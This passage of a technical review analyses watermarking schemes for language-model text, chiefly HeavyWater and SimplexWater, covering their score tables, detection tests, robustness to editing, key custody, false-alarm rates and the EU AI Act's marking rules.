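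The argument in the appendix of *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* omits this. It starts from a heavier tail, which means a larger Q(u) close to u = 1, and then assumes a larger Q(u) all the way down to 1 − λ. That is impossible with equal variances, because a distribution with a larger Q(u) in the far tail must have a smaller Q(u) nearer the middle.

How much this matters for HeavyWater depends on the spread of its lognormal distribution, which Tsur and colleagues do not report. A small log-standard-deviation makes the scores almost Gaussian, and a large one strengthens the pattern in the table. They chose the lognormal because it gave the best detection in their experiments, although the Gamma family, which includes the exponential, had the largest tail integral in their theoretical calculation.

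They also prove a version of the theorem for a finite number of columns, but it doesn't cover HeavyWater. The proof requires sub-exponential scores, whose tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential's. Tsur and colleagues wrongly list the lognormal as an example, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential's. The limit for large k still holds, because it requires only a finite mean.

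Heavy tails also have a drawback on ordinary text, because unwatermarked tokens occasionally get a very high score by chance, which skews the distribution of the average score upwards. With the lognormal in the table and 300 tokens, ordinary text would exceed a z-score of 3.09 roughly three times as often as a normal distribution predicts.

### A fixed number of columns

Because their tables are small, HeavyWater needs only 10 random bits per token and SimplexWater about 17. The Gumbel watermark draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 3.2 million bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at 32-bit precision.

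A fixed number of columns can weaken detection, however. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) shows this for a related scheme, textGrain. OpenAI began rolling out textGrain to ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union in October 2026 (Slashdot, *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). textGrain builds on the optimal-transport watermarks of Tsur and colleagues. The generator sorts the vocabulary into blocks, draws a fresh table of standardized Gumbel scores for each token, and solves a transport problem with a cap on how strongly S may determine the output. The cap preserves some variety in the output when a prompt is repeated.

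For the Gumbel watermark, the signal from a nearly certain token is proportional to the entropy of P. With a fixed number of columns, it is proportional only to 1 − λ, because the unlikely token can at best always land in its single best column. That makes the signal smaller by a factor of about log(1/(1 − λ)). In HeavyWater, which has 1,024 columns, this limit applies once the unlikely token's probability drops below about 0.001. The 99.9% filter removes most such tokens anyway, and the generator then writes the likely token without a watermark.

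Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also examine detectors that average the scores, as Tsur and colleagues assume. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, averaging detects the watermark in long texts whenever any test of the scores can, although a more elaborate test makes the rate of missed watermarks fall faster. For the Gumbel watermark, averaging misses some heavily edited or very predictable texts that a better test would catch. With a better test, the Gumbel watermark may be hard to improve on. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) proves that it is nearly optimal for a detector without access to the model, if the next-token distributions are independent draws from a suitably symmetric source. The tail theorem compares score tables only for a detector that averages the scores.

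## Test results and what a detection shows about a text's origin

Tsur and colleagues tested both watermarks on the three open models whose predictions they had measured, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered questions from Finance-QA and completed source files from LCC, a code-completion dataset. The researchers compared the two watermarks with the red-green list, the Gumbel watermark, SynthID-Text, the Correlated Channel and the inverse-transform watermark, which Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the inverse-transform watermark, the key supplies a random ordering of the vocabulary and one random number, and the generator adds up token probabilities in that order until the total passes the number.

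The tests measure detection by the p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. They plot it as −log₁₀ p, so a value of 3 means one chance in a thousand. They measure distortion by cross-entropy, the average of −log P(x) over the tokens of the watermarked text. Because P is the model's original distribution, a strong coupling can't artificially lower the cross-entropy, as it could the perplexity figures in *Optimized Couplings*. Cross-entropy is still a one-sided measure, because a generator that always wrote the most likely token would change the text a great deal and get an excellent score.

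Without tilting, HeavyWater gave the strongest detection of the schemes tested. SimplexWater beat the red-green list at every level of distortion. Tilting strengthened both new watermarks but slightly increased cross-entropy. When Llama2-7B answered finance questions, HeavyWater and SimplexWater also needed the fewest tokens to reach p = 0.001.

The most quoted figure comes from a test on code with Llama2-7B. Tsur and colleagues took a red-green watermark of strength 2, kept its hash function, and used their own score tables and couplings. This raised −log₁₀ p by up to 250% and reduced distortion. A 250% rise would lower a p-value of 0.01 to 0.0000001. The 250% figure is the best result over several hash functions and window lengths, so a typical gain is smaller.

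### The lead over the Gumbel watermark

The Gumbel watermark is harder to beat than red-green because it is also distortion-free and is simpler to run. Tsur and colleagues compared the schemes on four WaterBench tasks with 200 prompts each. Each cell lists −log₁₀ p and then the quality score, and higher is better for both. Their table has no row for the unwatermarked model, and its column of percentage changes has inconsistent signs, but the sizes of the changes imply the baselines given here.

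| Task | No watermark | HeavyWater | SimplexWater | Gumbel | Inverse transform | Red-green, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 21.02 | 8.09 / 21.48 | 4.99 / 21.90 | 8.01 / 21.20 | 3.69 / 21.27 | 7.08 / 21.19 |
| News summaries | 26.37 | 3.49 / 25.67 | 2.70 / 25.86 | 3.17 / 25.69 | 1.59 / 25.74 | 3.78 / 25.74 |
| Knowledge memorization | 5.52 | 1.61 / 5.73 | 0.98 / 5.71 | 1.09 / 5.66 | 0.79 / 5.38 | 0.91 / 5.82 |
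| Knowledge understanding | 30.50 | 0.31 / 32.59 | 0.92 / 31.50 | 0.40 / 33.42 | 1.05 / 27.93 | 0.30 / 33.83 |

HeavyWater's lead over Gumbel is small. Its p-value is lower by a factor of 1.2 on long answers and by a factor of two on news summaries. On the concept questions in the last row, the p-values are 0.49 for HeavyWater and 0.40 for Gumbel. Neither is detectable there, and no scheme reaches even the 5% level (−log₁₀ p = 1.3). *WaterSearch* (2025) attributes the general difficulty with short answers to how few tokens they give a detector.

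Even HeavyWater's small lead on long answers is doubtful, because Tsur and colleagues tested the two schemes differently. They calculated Gumbel's p-values from the exact distribution of its scores. For HeavyWater they used a z-test, which treats the average score as normally distributed. They describe this approximation as very accurate at 300 tokens, but a p-value near one in a hundred million depends on the far tail, where heavy-tailed scores depart most from the normal curve. For a lognormal table with a log-standard-deviation of 1, a rough calculation suggests that ordinary text would reach such a score at least a hundred times as often as the z-test implies. That would cut HeavyWater's 8.09 to about 6. A narrower lognormal would bring a smaller error, but even a fairly small error would erase a lead of 0.08.

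SimplexWater falls well behind Gumbel on long answers, although its 0/1 scores should do slightly better at λ = 0.75. Real text mixes very different kinds of token, and SimplexWater is strongest between two extremes. Where many words would fit, a 0/1 score can exceed its average by at most one standard deviation, while a Gumbel score can go much higher. SimplexWater also falls behind where the next word is nearly certain. It would need about 1.8 times as much text to match HeavyWater's reported p-value on long answers.

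Tsur and colleagues also counted how many of 200 finance answers had p-values below a given threshold, and found the same ranking. They computed error bars by repeatedly picking 150 of the 200 answers and recalculating. These subsets overlap heavily, so if no answer appears twice in a subset, the error bars are a little over half as wide as they should be.

### Quality on real tasks

If the side information is fresh at every token, a distortion-free watermark leaves the probability of every complete answer unchanged, so its expected score on any task equals that of the unwatermarked model. Yet the four distortion-free schemes in the table range from 27.93 to 33.42 on concept questions. Differences of a few points on that task are therefore mostly noise and can't show that a watermark improves or harms the answers. Another reason for caution is that the red-green list at strength 3 scored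 33.83 here but 26.58 in *Optimized Couplings*.

The conference poster adds a test of whether generated programs actually work. It gives the share of problems that a model solved at least once in five or ten attempts:

| Attempts allowed | No watermark | SimplexWater | Gumbel | Red-green | HeavyWater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20.7% | 22.7% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Ten | 28.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 27.8% |

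Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the same figures under HumanEval in *Functional Coding on HumanEval (pass@k)* (2026). HumanEval has only 164 Python problems, so each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The results rule out a collapse in code quality but show little else, and Tsur and colleagues would need a far larger test to rank the watermarks.

Results from another group suggest that an average guarantee may not protect a particular deployment. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) compares 1,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one not, that models gave using supplied documents. Under one unbiased scheme, δ-reweighting, 7.1% of the answers changed from correct to incorrect and 3.5% changed the other way. If the watermark had only redrawn each answer from the same distribution, the two figures should be about equal, and a difference of 36 answers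 is too large to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that hashing repeats values of S, while the guarantee holds only on average over fresh values. Tsur and colleagues' watermarks could have the same problem when an operator hashes real text.

### Hashing, editing and speed

Most of their experiments avoid that situation. The generator combines the key with a counter that goes up by one with each token, so S never depends on the text. This matches the independence that the theorems assume, but it is fragile in practice. If someone deletes the first sentence, the detector's counter is wrong for every later token, and it has to search for the right alignment.

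Tsur and colleagues tried several hash functions with SimplexWater, based on the minimum, sum or product of the preceding token IDs, and report little difference. They write in one appendix sentence that the choice of hash makes a significant difference, but the captions and surrounding text contradict this, so the sentence is probably missing a "not". They did not repeat the full study for HeavyWater because, they explain, both watermarks use the same algorithm.

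They did not design either watermark to survive editing, and tested only three kinds of damage:

- converting the whole text to lowercase;
- misspelling each word with a probability of 0.1;
- replacing each character with a neighboring key with a probability of 0.05, which damages nearly a quarter of five-letter words.

Their schemes had the strongest detection in three of four cases and were competitive in the fourth. The comparison covered only Gumbel and a red-green list at strength 1, a weak setting they chose to keep distortion similar. They did not test paraphrasing, translation or reordering sentences, which are closer to what people do when they revise a draft.

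Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee give a way to estimate how much editing a watermark can survive. In their model, an editor replaces some tokens with words unrelated to the key. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the most likely token has a probability of about 0.9 each time. By their growth rates, a detector that averages scores needs roughly a tenth of the tokens to keep their watermark, while the best possible test for the Gumbel watermark needs only about 3%. The rates leave out constant factors, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. Tsur and colleagues likewise expect that better tests could improve on averaging.

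Slower generation is a modest drawback. On Llama2-7B, SimplexWater, HeavyWater and SynthID-Text each added about 30% to generation time, while the three simpler schemes (Gumbel, inverse transform and red-green) added about 10%. Solving the transport problem takes the same amount of computation regardless of model size, so the percentage should be lower for a larger model that spends more time on each prediction.

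### Later work on predictable text

Independent tests of HeavyWater and SimplexWater are hard to find, and other groups working on code have compared their own methods with older ones. In both the red-green list and the Correlated Channel, the two most likely tokens often land on the same list. *SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) removes this weakness from the red-green list by sorting the tokens by probability and pairing them in that order. The key then decides which token of each pair is green, so the top two are always on different lists.

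On HumanEval programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the detection rate of a plain red-green list from 22% to 39% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best combination in this test added a detector that gives more weight to unpredictable tokens and reached 51%, so it still missed about half of the watermarked programs. Because the watermark distorts P, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 31.8% to between 26% and 30%, depending on the variant.

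Unlike HeavyWater's detector, a detector for SSG needs the model, and preferably the prompt, because the pairs depend on the model's predictions.

SynthID-Text might also have performed better in Tsur and colleagues' tests if its tournament rounds had been weaker. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) studies watermarks that apply several layers one after another, as SynthID-Text does with its rounds. On texts of 250 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, moderately weakened layers gave the best detection.

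### From a detection to a claim about origin

Tsur and colleagues state in their abstract that watermarks "enable authentication of text provenance", curb misuse and promote trust in AI. They conclude that their work contributes to authenticating provenance and promoting trust. Their experiments test only whether a detector can distinguish watermarked tokens from unwatermarked ones.

A detection is evidence that a program with a particular key chose many of the words. If the operator has kept the key secret, the text probably came from that operator's system. The person who submitted the text may not have asked the system for it, since they may have quoted it or received it from someone else. A watermark also doesn't show whether the text is true or why anyone wrote it. A multi-bit scheme such as ArcMark could narrow the source to a model version or a user account, but it would not identify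 the person who entered the prompt.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because the text may be too short or too predictable, or may come from a model with no watermark or a different key. A user can also rewrite a text to remove its watermark, so Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, treat resistance to removal as a separate requirement from leaving the output distribution unchanged.

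What a positive result shows about a text's origin depends on how common watermarked text is. Suppose a detector checks a million texts, of which 1% are watermarked. It catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 9,500 texts correctly and 990 wrongly, so about one flag in eleven is a mistake. If only 0.1% of the texts are watermarked, it flags 950 correctly and 999 wrongly. A p-value of 0.001 therefore does not mean there is a 99.9% probability that the text came from the model.

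A stricter threshold solves much of this. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the detector would raise about one false alarm in the whole collection, and watermarked texts would have to be about 1.8 times as long for it to still catch 95% of them. But the nominal false-alarm rate may be wrong for a particular kind of text. At a 1% threshold, Gu and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 8.5% on HumanEval and 13.6% on another set of Python problems for unwatermarked LLaMA-3-8B code. Repetition in code is a plausible cause, because a phrase that scores high by chance adds that score each time it appears. Anyone who wants to use a detection to accuse someone should first measure the false-alarm rate on similar writing.

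### Who holds the key

The operator uses the same key to embed and detect these watermarks. Anyone who can run the detector independently can therefore produce text that passes it, and could make an unrelated text look like the operator's output. This gives the operator a strong reason to keep the key private and offer detection as a service. A teacher or court then has to send the text to the operator and trust its answer.

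When many companies watermark their text, a checker also has to try many keys. Testing each of the million texts against ten keys, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per key, would raise the number of false alarms from 990 to about 9,900, more than the number of correct flags. The checker can prevent this by using a stricter threshold for each key, which again requires longer texts.

Openly released models are a more basic difficulty. SimplexWater and HeavyWater change how software samples from P, not the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can use ordinary sampling and produce text with no watermark. A developer could try to train a watermark into the weights, but that is a different technique from the one Tsur and colleagues analyze, and later training may weaken the watermark.

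### European law and watermarks in use

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a watermark, and it exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Article 50 has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

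A voluntary code of practice accompanies the article. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several marking techniques together, on the view that no single one was sufficient. Combining techniques is harder for text. An image file can carry a signed record of its origin, but plain text loses any such record when someone copies and pastes it. A statistical watermark stays with the words.

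Under a separate rule in the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A watermark in an unlabeled news article does not prove a breach, because detection doesn't show whether that review took place.

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini app since 2024. The work of Calmon and his co-authors has influenced a commercial product most clearly through OpenAI's textGrain. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, textGrain's developers introduced it to comply with the EU's provenance rules. The cap that preserves variety in textGrain's output also makes detection harder. In their analysis, when the cap is small, the length of text needed for detection is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap one quarter as large requires about four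 times as much text.
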